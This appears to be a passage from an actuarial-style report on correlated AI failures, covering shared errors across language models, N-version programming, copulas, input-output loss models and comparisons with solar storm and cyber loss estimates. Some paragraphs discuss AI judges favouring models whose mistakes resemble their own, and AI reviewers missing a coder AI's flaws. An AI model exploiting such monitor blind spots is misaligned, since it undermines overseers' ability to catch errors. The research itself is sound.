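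The largest measurements come from multiple-choice tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on one set of about 12,000 questions and 71 models on another set of about 14,000. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time on the first set and 60 percent on the second. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 13 percent of the time on the first set and 33 percent on the second.

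Models from the same company agreed more often, by 6.6 percentage points on the first set and 2.2 on the second. Accuracy mattered more on the second set. If both models in a pair were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agreed on about 13 percentage points more of their shared errors.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate résumés, and simulated a market of 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers' preferences had been random and independent, 0.3 percent of applicants would have received no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent received none. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable for the job, and good screeners should agree about them.

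More accurate models agree more often because both are right more often, so a fair comparison has to correct for accuracy. Two independent models with 90 percent accuracy would both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of questions. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) subtracted the agreement expected by chance and counted two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group. Similarity still rose with accuracy. Harder questions explained little of the trend, and using a different type of architecture did not seem to be enough to remove it.

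This trend affects the increasingly common safeguard of using one model to check another. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for the models' accuracy.

### How much of the correlation is real

Some of these figures exaggerate how alike the models are. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The errors of two models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. But Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Both models' errors therefore contain the same outcome, and this alone makes them correlated. Suppose that half of the events happen and that two forecasters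 guess at random around 50 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Their errors have a correlation of

$$\frac{0.25}{0.25 + 0.04} \approx 0.86$$

although their guesses have nothing in common. Better evidence of a shared bias is that all three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

Spiro also tested whether human forecasters had begun to share the models' errors after ChatGPT became available, and found no clear effect. But the test had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, so the result offers little reassurance to firms that rely on people as a backup.

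A few extreme questions can also dominate a correlation. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough numerical estimates, and their errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.83. Methods that limit the influence of extreme cases gave 0.64 to 0.67. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026), a Claude model and a Gemini model had a correlation of 0.96 when estimating statistical relationships, close to the 0.99 between two Gemini models. But these figures rest on 34 estimates, and on real datasets the correlations fell when the analysis removed one pattern shared by the models' errors.

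Tests can create correlation. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that, apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern shared across 24 models was a preference for certain answer letters, and that one small model accounted for most of it. Mistakes in the answer key are another cause. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) identified 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, on which all 37 models in the study were marked wrong, and in some cases the models agreed because the key was wrong.

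Other apparent distortions are real risks that a loss model should include. Models are more likely to give some wrong answers than others, perhaps because those answers match a common misconception in the training data. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by using other models to estimate how often two wrong answers to each question coincide. That correction makes sense for identifying pairs of models that are unusually alike, but an insurer should not apply it, because a misconception shared by every model would cause losses for all of their users.

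Together, the studies give good evidence that separately built models share more errors than they would if their errors were independent. They do not give a single value of $r$ for a loss model, because the correlation depends on the task, the choice of models and the definition of an error.

### One bug in many programs

Some safety-critical systems run several separately written programs and let them vote, which protects against errors only if the programs fail on different inputs. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested this by having 27 programmers write the same missile-defense program without communicating. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI. Combinations of five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages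 produced 69 programs, of which 48 passed a screening of 200 cases. When those 48 were run on a million random inputs, at least two failed together on 429 of them, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

Most of the failures came from one mistake in geometry. The program had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many of the AI-written versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. This bug appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agents. Among pairs in which both programs had some failures, 55 percent of pairs from different agents failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 65 percent of pairs from the same agent.

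Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a group of three that decided by majority. But more than half of the single-program failures came from one very bad program, which failed on 10,469 inputs and which two better programs could usually outvote. The worst group of three still failed on 419 inputs, almost as many as a typical program with the shared bug. Voting removed isolated errors but not the ones that programs had in common, much as the variance formula predicts.

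Models can also share a mistake because something is missing from their training data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyzes several models trained on the same sample. Suppose that one qualified applicant in 1,000 belongs to an unusual group and that the sample contains 1,000 people. The sample then has a 37 percent chance of including nobody from the group. If it includes nobody, none of the models has any evidence that such applicants are qualified, and all of them may reject the same person. Five models trained on five separate samples would all lack that evidence less than 1 percent of the time. Retraining on the same sample with different random settings can reduce errors caused by those settings, but it can't add the missing people to the sample.

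Language models train on far more data than this, and different companies' data only partly overlap. The example still shows how accurate models can fail together on rare cases, the kind of failure an average correlation describes worst.

### The same correlation with different worst years

Take 1,000 firms that each have a 1 percent chance of an AI failure in any year. In Model A, there is a 0.5 percent chance each year of a shock that makes each firm fail with a probability of 60 percent. In all other years, the firms fail independently with a probability of 0.704 percent, which brings the total to 1 percent. The chance that two given firms both fail in the same year is

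$$0.005 \times 0.6^2 + 0.995 \times 0.00704^2 \approx 0.00185$$

Subtracting the $0.01^2$ expected from independent firms, and dividing by $0.01 \times 0.99$, gives a correlation of about 0.18.

In Model B, the failure probability itself varies from year to year, with no separate shock. It follows a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, and is close to zero in most years and occasionally high. Firms fail independently given each year's probability. Analysts can set this model, called a beta-binomial, to have the same 1 percent average and the same correlation as Model A.

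| | Model A: rare shock | Model B: beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per year | 10 | 10 |
| Correlation between two firms | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Chance that at least 100 firms fail | 0.5% | 3% |
| Chance that at least 500 firms fail | 0.5% | 0.08% |
| Failures in a 100-year event | About 15 | About 220 |
| Failures in a 250-year event | About 590 | About 330 |

An insurer that prepared for the 100-year event would need almost fifteen times as much capital under Model B as under Model A. For the 250-year event, it would need nearly twice as much under Model A as under Model B. The insurer could not determine which model to use from the average loss and the correlation alone.

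Past data may not reveal the correlation. If Model A were true, there would be a 90 percent chance of seeing no shock in 20 years of records. Without a shock, the records would contain about seven failures a year with no sign that they were related, and an analyst would reasonably conclude that the firms fail independently.

Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that correlations between pairs of systems cannot determine how often a whole group fails. Suppose that each of three systems fails half the time and that each pair fails together a quarter of the time, as independent systems would. All three might fail together a quarter of the time, with exactly one failing the rest of the time. Or exactly two might fail three quarters of the time, with none failing the rest of the time. The pairwise correlations are the same in both cases, but all three systems fail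 together 25 percent of the time in the first case and never in the second.

Chen then measured this for 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 5.2 percent of 330 mathematics problems. A Gaussian copula, which builds the joint distribution from the correlations between pairs, predicted about 2.3 percent. A Clayton copula, which allows for tail dependence, predicted 2.6 percent. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* lists the Gaussian copula among its suggested tools for AI catastrophes, but here it predicted less than half the observed rate of total failure. Chen attributes the gap to problems that defeat every model at once, which resemble the shock in Model A more than the smooth variation in Model B.

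The 5.2 percent comes from only 17 problems that all 67 models failed, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent. An error in the answer key would also count as a joint failure. The result concerns difficult mathematics, where a joint failure means that nobody gets an answer. Businesses mostly give AI easier work, where a failure could be widespread without affecting all 67 models, since a few of them probably handle most of the traffic.

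### Testing for failures that happen together

Chen's approach suggests that a useful test would measure how often most of the systems that matter fail together when given the same inputs, weighting each system by how many businesses depend on it. Many developers and independent testers already give many models the same questions, so they could publish this figure with little extra work if they kept the individual answers.

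The format of the questions strongly affects how many joint failures a test records. A model that doesn't know the answer to a four-option question will still guess correctly a quarter of the time. If 67 models guessed independently, at least one would almost certainly be right, and the test would record no total failure. This may be why Chen found more joint failures after removing the options from a set of graduate-level science questions. All the models were then wrong on 12.7 percent of them. Businesses usually ask AI open-ended questions, so tests for a loss model should do the same. Ali's results suggest that testers should also vary the prompts and random settings, to avoid mistaking an effect of the test for a property of the models.

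Testers need a large sample to measure how often systems fail together when such failures are rare. If all the systems fail on 1 input in 10,000, testers would need about 170,000 inputs to see 17 cases. They can find failures faster by concentrating on inputs that seem likely to cause trouble, such as unusual documents, misleading news or sudden changes in the kind of customer. But then they can't tell from the test how often such inputs occur in ordinary use, which they would need to know to estimate a yearly rate.

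The trading experiment could be a better stress test if the false comments contained evidence without instructions and the simulated market included models from several providers. If the models still made the same mistake, it would be harder to attribute that to obedience or to one company's training methods.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a ratio for systems in which one AI checks another, and calculating it requires no model of the tail. The ratio is the share of tasks left with an undetected flaw, divided by the share expected if the two AIs failed independently. Suppose an AI coder introduces a flaw in 10 percent of tasks, and an AI reviewer misses 20 percent of flaws that testers have planted separately. If the two failed independently, 2 percent of tasks would have an undetected flaw. If the reviewer in fact misses 40 percent of the coder's own flaws, the share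 is 4 percent and the ratio is 2. A company could measure this on its own products and use the higher miss rate in its fragility curves.

Outages require a different exercise. A firm that switches off its AI as a drill doesn't learn whether its backup provider could cope if thousands of other firms switched to it at the same time. Providers could test this by simulating the extra traffic, or a regulator could arrange for many firms to move to their backups on the same day.

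Analysts can therefore measure dependence in extreme conditions for some AI failures but not for others. Where systems share a known model or provider, analysts can calculate the dependence from the map of those links, much as storm modelers do. For separately built systems, researchers can show that errors are correlated on ordinary tests, but they have only begun to measure how often many systems fail together. An analyst who needs a number for those systems should run several statistical models of extreme joint failures, including one with a rare shock, and report how much the estimate changes.

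### Whether a second provider helps

Using several providers helps with failures that belong to one company, such as a broken data center or a bad update, but it helps much less with wrong answers. In a smaller test of 15 models on a mixed set of questions, Chen found an average correlation of 0.53 between errors of models from the same family and 0.46 between those from different families. By the variance formula, averaging two equally accurate models leaves 76 percent of a single model's variance if they come from the same family and 73 percent if they come from different families. Most of the benefit comes from adding a second model, and choosing it from another company adds little. The gap between the two correlations was even smaller on a harder set of questions.

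One reason AI systems fail together is that different companies often train on the same public text. Ghanem points out that changing vendors changes the training procedure and perhaps the underlying model, but usually leaves much of the data the same. A different kind of check, such as a conventional program that tests whether an invoice adds up, can be more independent than a second language model, but it only catches the errors it was designed for.

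A second model also helps only if someone can tell which answer is right. On the mixed set of questions, the best single model was right 92.3 percent of the time and at least one of the 15 models was right 96.7 percent of the time, so choosing correctly every time would have gained 4.4 percentage points. Chen tried four automatic methods of choosing, and none reliably improved accuracy. For a business, disagreement between two models may be more useful as a warning that a person should look at the case, though this would miss any case where both models give the same wrong answer.

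Seeking out unusual models also has a drawback, because they may be less accurate. In Kim and colleagues' simulated job market, employers made the best hires when each used a company's latest model, even though these models were more alike than a random selection. Each firm has good reason to choose one of the most accurate models, and if those are also the most similar, these choices will make failures more correlated across firms.

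Even for outages, backups can make it more common for all firms to lose service at once. In the earlier example of two services that are each down on 1 percent of days, a 10 percent chance of overload raised the frequency of days with both down from 1 in 10,000 to about 21 in 10,000. Suppose 1,000 firms are split evenly between two such providers, and the overload comes from firms switching automatically when their own provider fails. Each firm then loses service on only about 0.2 percent of days, instead of 1 percent without a backup, so an individual firm would be right to buy one. But whenever one firm loses service, all of them do. An insurer covering all 1,000 firms would therefore have fewer claims on average but a total loss about twenty times as often, unless the providers kept enough spare capacity to take each other's customers.

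## How losses spread between industries and how long they last

A blackout in Ohio can stop a factory in Texas that still has electricity, if the factory needs parts made in Ohio. An AI failure could similarly stop a firm that uses no AI, if one of its suppliers depended on the model that failed. Loss modelers therefore have to trace losses from the units that failed to the businesses that trade with them, and estimate how long the disruption lasts. Solar storm modelers have well-established mathematics for tracing losses, but they rely mostly on assumptions to estimate duration.

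### Following a loss along the supply chain

The economist Wassily Leontief developed the input-output model from tables of what each industry buys from the others. Let $x$ be the list of industries' outputs and $f$ the final demand for each product, meaning what households, governments and other final users buy. The matrix $A$ holds the industries' recipes: its entry $a_{ij}$ is the amount of product $i$, in dollars, that industry $j$ needs for each dollar of its own output. Total output has to cover what industries use and what final users buy, so $x = Ax + f$, which gives

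$$x = (I - A)^{-1} f$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, the matrix version of the number 1. Take two industries with

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.3 \\ 0.1 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first column means that industry 1 needs 20 cents of its own product and 10 cents of industry 2's for each dollar of output. If final demand for industry 1's product falls by 10, it produces 10 less, so it needs 2 less of its own product and 1 less of industry 2's. Those cuts lead to further cuts of 0.7 in industry 1 and 0.6 in industry 2, and each later round is smaller. In total, output falls by 13.3 in industry 1 and 2.2 in industry 2, and the formula gives these totals in one step.

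The two falls in output add up to 15.6, but GDP falls by only 10. Output counts a part twice, once when the supplier sells it and again in the price of the finished product, while GDP counts only the value each industry adds. Industry 1 adds 70 cents per dollar of output and industry 2 adds 30, so the lost value is $13.3 \times 0.7 + 2.2 \times 0.3 = 10$. Reporting the fall in output as a fall in GDP would overstate the loss by more than half.

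Leontief's model follows losses upstream, to suppliers that lose orders. For losses downstream, to customers that lose supplies, economists use a supply-driven version named after Ambica Ghosh. It fixes the share of each industry's output that goes to each buyer, instead of fixing the recipes. If $B$ holds these shares and $v$ is the value that each industry adds, then

$$x = v\,(I - B)^{-1}$$

with $x$ and $v$ written as rows. If both industries in the example normally produce 100, $B$ happens to equal $A$. A fall of 10 in the value added by industry 1 then reduces the two outputs by 13.3 and 6.7. Industry 2 loses three times as much as in the upstream case because it buys three times as much from industry 1 as it sells to it.

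The supply-driven version is controversial as a description of how businesses behave, as Oughton, Renton and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Assessing the economic benefits of space weather mitigation investment decisions*, a study of New Zealand. The formula implies that a bakery given extra flour would produce more bread without more bakers or ovens. The study therefore uses both versions, each with two ways of measuring the initial shock. For a nationwide three-day blackout followed by up to three days of repairs, the four estimates range from 1.75 to 3.58 billion New Zealand dollars.

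### Losses outside the blackout

*Quantifying the daily economic impact of extreme space weather* (Oughton, Skelton and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known application to solar storms. The researchers had no detailed map of the grid, so they assumed that the storm would black out a band of geomagnetic latitude (latitude relative to the magnetic poles). They modeled four such bands, three of them 5.5 degrees wide and the fourth 15.5 degrees wide. In the model, a state lost power if the center of its population lay inside the band, and a state without power produced nothing for the day. They then used trade data for 40 countries and 35 industries to calculate the upstream and downstream losses.

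| Center of the band | Share of US population without power | US loss per day | Loss abroad per day | Share of total loss inside the blackout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55° | 8% | $6.2 billion | $0.8 billion | 46% |
| 45° | 23% | $16.5 billion | $2.2 billion | 46% |
| 50° | 44% | $37.7 billion | $4.8 billion | 46% |
| 50°, wide band | 66% | $41.5 billion | $7.0 billion | 58% |

On average, only 49 percent of the estimated cost arose inside the blackout area. Another 39 percent fell elsewhere in the United States and 12 percent abroad, where China, Canada and Mexico lost the most. Manufacturing was the hardest-hit industry in every case.

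The estimates for the larger blackouts look too high. The country loses 91 percent of its daily GDP when 44 percent of the population is without power, and all of it when 66 percent is, although a third of Americans still have electricity. The estimated loss would be even higher if the researchers hadn't capped it at a full day's GDP. They describe their results as an upper bound on lost production, though the results leave out spoiled goods, damaged equipment and civil unrest. The choice of states also affects the estimates. California keeps its power in all four blackouts because Los Angeles and San Diego shift its center of population south, even though it depends heavily on electricity from neighboring states that lose power.

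Schulte in den Bäumen, Moran and colleagues (2014), in *How severe space weather can disrupt global supply chains*, found a similar split in a model of 187 countries. They simulated a storm like that of 1989 over the Americas, Europe or East Asia that cut the electricity supply by 10 percent where it was strongest. In these simulations the world lost 2.4 to 3.4 trillion dollars over a year, about half of it outside the countries that the storm hit. Some oil exporters gained, because the model assumes that they can use the oil that damaged economies no longer buy. The model does not show whether there would be demand for that oil at home.

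When a shock hits suppliers and customers together, less of the loss can spread through trade, so it would be a mistake to use the ratio from these studies to double the direct loss from an AI failure. If a blackout stops a flour mill, a bakery in the next state loses its supplies. But if the mill and the bakery both rely on the same AI model and both stop, the bakery doesn't need the missing flour. The widest blackout shows a milder form of this overlap. Its direct loss was larger than in the other three, but its indirect loss within the United States was smaller than in the 44 percent case, partly because fewer firms were left outside the blackout zone.

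### Cheap inputs that firms cannot do without

Both versions of the input-output model keep trading patterns fixed. Firms cannot switch suppliers, draw on inventories or make up lost production with overtime. Prices also do not rise when goods are scarce, though higher prices would normally direct those goods to the buyers who need them most. These assumptions make the estimated losses too high, and the error grows with the length of the disruption because real firms have more time to adapt. More elaborate models let prices and purchases change, and the New Zealand study suggests using them for the lower end of a range and input-output models for the upper end.

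Fixed recipes can also make the loss far too small, because they measure dependence by spending. Electricity is a minor cost for most businesses, but few can operate without it. Sprintson and Oughton (2025), in *Assessing the Sensitivities of Input-Output Methods for Natural Hazard-Induced Power Outage*, tested how much this matters by applying three variants of the model to real US blackouts. For the one that followed Hurricane Ian in 2022, they started from the same count of households without power and got these indirect losses within the United States:

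- 29 million dollars with an inoperability model, which covers only upstream losses
- 77 million dollars with the Leontief and Ghosh models combined
- 3.78 billion dollars with a model that treats electricity as critical, so that every industry loses the same percentage of its business as the electricity industry does.

The highest estimate is about 130 times the lowest. Measuring the outage from satellite images of lights at night, instead of by counting households, nearly quadrupled all three estimates.

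These results also cast doubt on whether input-output estimates are always upper bounds. An earlier study put the indirect loss from the 2021 Texas blackouts at 664 million dollars, which is more than any estimate Sprintson and Oughton got from the first two variants and much less than any they got from the third. The earlier figure also came from an inoperability model, so it doesn't show which variant is right. Sprintson and Oughton advise relying less on the totals than on which industries suffer most, but even these rankings agreed only partly for Texas. Finance and business services came first among private industries in both rankings they compared, followed by education and health in one and by mining in the other.

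AI raises the same problem. Suppose a firm spends 5 dollars a day on AI services and produces 1,000 dollars of output. Losing the AI for a day is a 5-dollar shortage if analysts measure dependence by spending, but it stops 1,000 dollars of output, 200 times as much, if they treat AI as critical. Which estimate is closer depends on whether the firm has a working fallback, and tables of purchases between industries don't include that information. Official tables also tend to group AI with other software and information services. Analysts should therefore calculate the direct loss from a map of business processes and their fragility curves, and use the input-output model only for the effects on the affected firms' suppliers and customers.

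### Why duration dominates the estimate

An inoperability model expresses an industry's loss as the share of its normal output that it cannot produce. The basic version is Leontief's model in different units, because dividing an industry's loss in Leontief's model by its normal output gives its inoperability. *An Inquiry Into The Economic Linkages Between The Swedish Air Transport Sector* (2023) sets out the proof, which it credits to Dietzenbacher and Miller. When both models are given the same shock, one model's result therefore does not independently confirm the other's.

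The dynamic version adds recovery. If $q(t)$ lists the inoperability of each industry on day $t$, then

$$q(t+1) = q(t) + K\left[A^* q(t) + c^* - q(t)\right]$$

Here $c^*$ is the outside disruption, $A^*$ is the recipe matrix in the new units, and $K$ sets how fast each industry adjusts. The expression in brackets is the gap between an industry's current state and the state that its trading partners and any remaining damage would allow. Each day, the industry closes part of that gap.

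The importance of speed is easiest to see in a single industry after the outside cause has gone. If inoperability starts at $q_0$ and shrinks smoothly by the same proportion each day until the industry is 99 percent recovered after $T$ days, the total loss, in days of normal output, is about

$$\frac{q_0\,T}{\ln 100} \approx \frac{q_0\,T}{4.6}$$

An industry that initially loses 40 percent of its output and takes 14 days to recover loses about 1.2 days of output in total, while one that takes 140 days loses about 12 days, so an error in the estimated recovery time causes a proportional error in the total loss.

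Recovery time after a solar storm is very uncertain because it depends on how many transformers merely trip and how many need replacing. A utility that has a spare can install it within weeks. Oughton and colleagues cited 2014 US government figures for the average wait for a new large transformer, which was 5 to 12 months from a domestic factory and 6 to 16 months from abroad. Large transformers are also so heavy that moving them requires special vehicles and permits. Some transformers may fail weeks or months after the storm that damaged them, which adds to the queue for replacements.

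Some experts think a solar storm would make the grid's voltage collapse before the transformers overheated, which would protect the equipment and allow power to return within days. Quebec's blackout in 1989 lasted about nine hours. Others expect widespread damage and blackouts lasting months. The later model by Oughton and colleagues estimates only a daily loss, so it doesn't require an assumption about how long the blackout lasts.

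Schulte in den Bäumen and colleagues assumed that the damage would last a year. Their total of 2.4 to 3.4 trillion dollars is 7 to 9 billion a day, about the same as the smallest of the four US blackouts, so the total is large mainly because of the assumed duration. Oughton (2021), in *The Economic Impact of Critical National Infrastructure Failure Due to Space Weather*, reviewed studies published up to 2017 and concluded that researchers had done little to test how their results changed with different assumptions about failure and restoration.

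Preparation can reduce both the duration and the area of an outage. *Quantifying the economic value of space weather forecasting for power grids* (Eastwood, Hapgood and colleagues, 2018) calculates losses from these two quantities for forecasts of different quality. *Assessing the economic impact of space weather on power distribution networks* (Knipp, 2019) reports the 2018 paper's estimate for a 1-in-30-year storm over western Europe. Better forecasts would roughly halve the affected area and reduce the direct cost from 9.3 billion euros to 3.7 billion. An AI developer gets a similar benefit from releasing an update to 5 percent of its customers first, as long as any fault shows up before the rest receive it.

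### How much of an AI failure can be undone

If duration matters this much, AI failures may be less costly than storms, because software is quick to repair. Johansmeyer (2024) makes this argument about cyberattacks in *Why Natural Catastrophes Will Always Be Worse than Cyber Catastrophes*. A 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid cut power to 230,000 people for up to six hours. Hurricane Ida destroyed over 22,000 poles and 5,261 transformers, and left 1.1 million people in Louisiana without power for more than a week. Johansmeyer concludes that how widely an event spreads matters less than how hard its damage is to reverse, and his record of past cyber losses is consistent with this.

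The argument applies well to AI outages. A developer that has kept the previous version of a model can often switch back within hours, for all customers at once. Customers can also catch up on much of the delayed work. Suppose an insurer processes 1,000 claims a day and loses its AI for two days. If it can then work 20 percent faster than normal, it clears the 2,000 waiting claims in ten days. Claimants wait longer, but an input-output model that counted two days of lost output would overstate the loss.

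Faults that produce wrong answers are different because someone has to notice them before switching back, and switching back does not correct the answers already given. The table divides each disruption into three stages. The times are rough judgments, not measurements.

| Event | Noticing the problem | Ending its cause | Repairing the consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar storm | Minutes | Days, as the storm passes | Hours to more than a year |
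| AI outage | Minutes | Usually hours | Days, mostly to clear backlogs |
| Faulty update | Hours to weeks | Hours | Depends on what the model did before anyone noticed |
| Flaw present since release | Months or years | Slow if no earlier version is free of it | Possibly years |

Good records can shorten a disruption as much as a quick technical repair can. In the earlier example, a lender's faulty update led to 100 wrong decisions out of 5,000 each day. If the lender noticed after 30 days, it would have 3,000 wrong decisions among 150,000. Switching back takes two hours and prevents further errors, but the lender still has to find the 3,000. Twenty employees who each recheck 100 decisions a day would need 75 working days to get through all 150,000. If the lender has kept the applications, it could run them through the correct version and review only those where the answer changes, which might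 take less than a week.

The lender won't be able to reverse some of the 3,000 decisions. It can refund a fee, but it can't give a rejected applicant a house that someone else has bought. The harm also grows each day the fault goes unnoticed, so a two-hour reversal does little to limit it if detection takes a month.

Corrupted records can take even longer to repair. If an AI note-taker has entered wrong doses in patients' files for a month, restoring a backup from before the fault would also erase a month of correct entries. Other hospitals and insurers may have copied the wrong doses by then. Some of the harm would come long after the fault had ended, just as a transformer damaged in a solar storm can fail weeks later.

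Physical damage can make losses continue long after the failure that caused them has been fixed. At New Zealand's aluminum smelter, the metal would solidify in the pots if the power were off for more than about four hours. Oughton and colleagues estimate that rebuilding would cost around 500 million New Zealand dollars and take many months. If an AI system controlling the power supply to such a plant failed for an afternoon, engineers might restore the software the same day, but the plant would still be out of action for months.

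Recovery can also depend on people who know how to do the work without the system. In Ukraine, crews restored power by going to substations and closing the switches by hand. A firm whose claims staff has shrunk from 100 people to 10 because AI does most of the work could get through a two-day outage by letting claims wait. But if a court ordered the model off the market and no substitute was ready, the firm would have to hire and train 90 people. Short outages would not reveal this weakness, so a recovery time estimated from them would be too low for a long one.

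A developer can't always withdraw a model. If it runs the model on its own servers, it can replace it for everyone, but it can't recall copies that users have downloaded. Each of those users has to install the corrected version, as website owners do with a security fix, and some never will.

Johansmeyer's argument therefore holds for most outages and for faults that someone notices quickly. It is weakest where the AI acts without review, changes records or controls equipment, and where the firm no longer has a manual fallback. These conditions are likely to become more common as businesses give AI more responsibility, so recovery may take longer than it did in past outages.

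### Six cyber disasters in an inoperability model

Actuarial researchers have already moved this part of the method from physical disasters to digital ones. Eling, Elvedi and Falco (2023), in *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risk Scenarios*, applied the dynamic inoperability model to six scenarios that insurers and academics had discussed before, using one method so that the results would be comparable. Eling, in *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks*, a later article on the work, gives these estimates for the United States:

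| Scenario | Estimated loss |
|---|---|
| Failure of a major cloud provider | $0.54–1.26 billion |
| Attack on internet backbone providers, with recovery in about a week | $1.5 billion |
| Attack on hospitals, with recovery in two to three weeks | $6.2–62.1 billion |
| Extortion through industrial control systems | $11.6–34.8 billion |
| Loss of city government systems | $23.3 billion |
| Coordinated attack on several critical industries | $24.2–47.1 billion |

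The model needs only the initial loss of capacity in each industry, the links between industries and the speed of recovery, so it works for any cause and could be applied to the failure of an AI model. But the researchers had to assume those inputs, and the results are very sensitive to them. The estimate for hospitals varies tenfold with the assumed recovery time and initial loss of capacity. The 2023 paper gave a range of 0.7 to 35 billion dollars across all the scenarios, and the top figure in the later article is nearly twice that maximum. Eling considers even the largest loss insurable because it is about 0.3 percent of US GDP, but that conclusion depends on recovery within weeks.

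The cloud scenario is the closest to an outage at an AI provider, and it has the smallest loss. Eling attributes this to the quick recovery. The low figure may also reflect how the model measures dependence, because cloud services, like electricity and AI, cost little compared with the business that relies on them. Insurers should check how much the estimate rises when the service is critical before they take the figure as reassurance about AI.

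The input-output calculation is also limited because it works with whole industries, while the users of an AI model are particular firms in many industries. *Systemic Cyber Risk and Aggregate Impacts* extends the calculation to incidents that start at individual firms. It also distinguishes cascading failures from common-cause and independent ones, although its loss model covers only cascades. With a map of which firms use which AI model, an analyst could add a common-cause failure by entering all the affected firms at once.

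The mathematics of this step therefore applies to AI, but the recovery times do not. Analysts can estimate recovery times for AI outages from incident records, at least up to a day or so. For wrong answers, they would need to know how long faults go unnoticed and how long firms take to correct the results, and few companies publish this information. Until more do, a modeler should calculate the loss separately for recovery in a day, a week, a month and a year, so that a user who disagrees about the duration can still use the estimate.

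## How far solar storm loss estimates agree with each other and with real storms

Published estimates of the cost of an extreme solar storm range from about $2 billion per day of blackout to $9.1 trillion over five years. Part of this gap exists because some estimates cover one day in the United States and others cover years of lost growth worldwide. But estimates of the same thing also disagree, which casts doubt on whether they are reliable enough for their intended use.

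### How three headline figures were made

*Solar storm risk to the north American electric grid* (2013), a report from the London insurance market Lloyd's, estimated that a storm like that of 1859 would cost the United States 0.6 to 2.6 trillion dollars. Scientists at the firm Atmospheric and Environmental Research developed the method. They simulated the storm's electric fields, used commercial grid data to calculate the current in each large transformer, and modeled how hot its windings would become. They expected a county to lose power if most of the transformers serving it failed. They concluded that 20 to 40 million people could be without electricity for 16 days to two years, depending largely on the supply of spare transformers. They calculated the cost by multiplying the electricity that customers would have used by a standard cost of interruption, which they assumed would grow in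 proportion to the length of the outage.

The low end of this cost range, 0.6 trillion dollars, is too high to be the cost of the shortest outage, 16 days, though anyone who reads the two ranges side by side could easily match them. Even if 40 million people shared the loss, it would come to 15,000 dollars each, more than three months of American GDP per person at the time.

Researchers at the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies estimated insured losses three years later. Oughton, Copic and colleagues (2016), in *Helios Solar Storm Scenario*, gave each US state a risk score based on its magnetic latitude and the conductivity of its rock. They then divided the state's transformers among five levels of damage, numbered from 0 (unaffected) through tripped, minor damage and major damage to 4 (destroyed). The share at level $k$ follows a binomial distribution:

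$$\binom{4}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{4-k}$$

The parameter $p$ is higher in states with a higher risk score. If $p$ is 0.5, about 6 percent of transformers are unaffected, 25 percent trip, 38 percent have minor damage, 25 percent have major damage and 6 percent are destroyed. No storm has damaged enough transformers to measure $p$, so the researchers chose values to represent different opinions about the damage. They assumed that each transformer serves an equal share of its state's population, and did not model the layout of the grid. Experts supplied the repair times.

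The scenario has three variants, all for the same storm.

| | Less damage | More damage | More damage, slower repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers damaged or destroyed | 132 | 417 | 417 |
| Time to reconnect a tripped transformer | 3 days | 3 days | 10 days |
| Time to repair minor damage without a spare | 91 days | 91 days | 152 days |
| People without power at first | 90 million | 145 million | 145 million |
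| US insured loss | $55 billion | $173 billion | $334 billion |
| World GDP lost over five years | $141 billion | $576 billion | $1,067 billion |

The extra damage triples the insured loss, and slower repairs nearly double it again. The estimated loss also depends on the economic model. For the worst variant, an input-output calculation gives a worldwide loss of 2.7 trillion dollars, two and a half times as much as a model in which the economy adjusts. The scenario's detailed results give 613 billion dollars as the worst loss of GDP for the United States alone, but its summary wrongly gives this as the loss for the whole world.

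More than 90 percent of the insured loss comes from policies that pay companies when their electricity supply fails. Oughton and colleagues assumed that a quarter of large companies have this cover. If only a tenth did, the lowest estimate would fall from 55 billion dollars to about 24 billion. Many such policies also require physical damage, and American courts have disagreed about whether a loss of power counts as damage. After the blackout of 2003, one court made an insurer pay for a supermarket group's spoiled food, while others rejected similar claims. Estimating the insured loss therefore involves guessing how courts will interpret the policies, even if the modeler understands the grid perfectly.

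The largest figures come from a scenario that Lloyd's and the same Cambridge center published in March 2025. *Counting the economic cost* puts the five-year loss to the world economy at 1.2 trillion dollars for the mildest of three levels and 9.1 trillion for the most severe, with a probability-weighted average of 2.4 trillion. The most severe level can have at most about 15 percent of the probability, because a larger share would push the average above 2.4 trillion even if the mildest level had all the rest. North America accounts for 755 billion dollars of the average, not far above the 613 billion that the worst Helios variant gives for the United States. The worldwide totals differ more, partly because the storm in Helios damages only the American grid.

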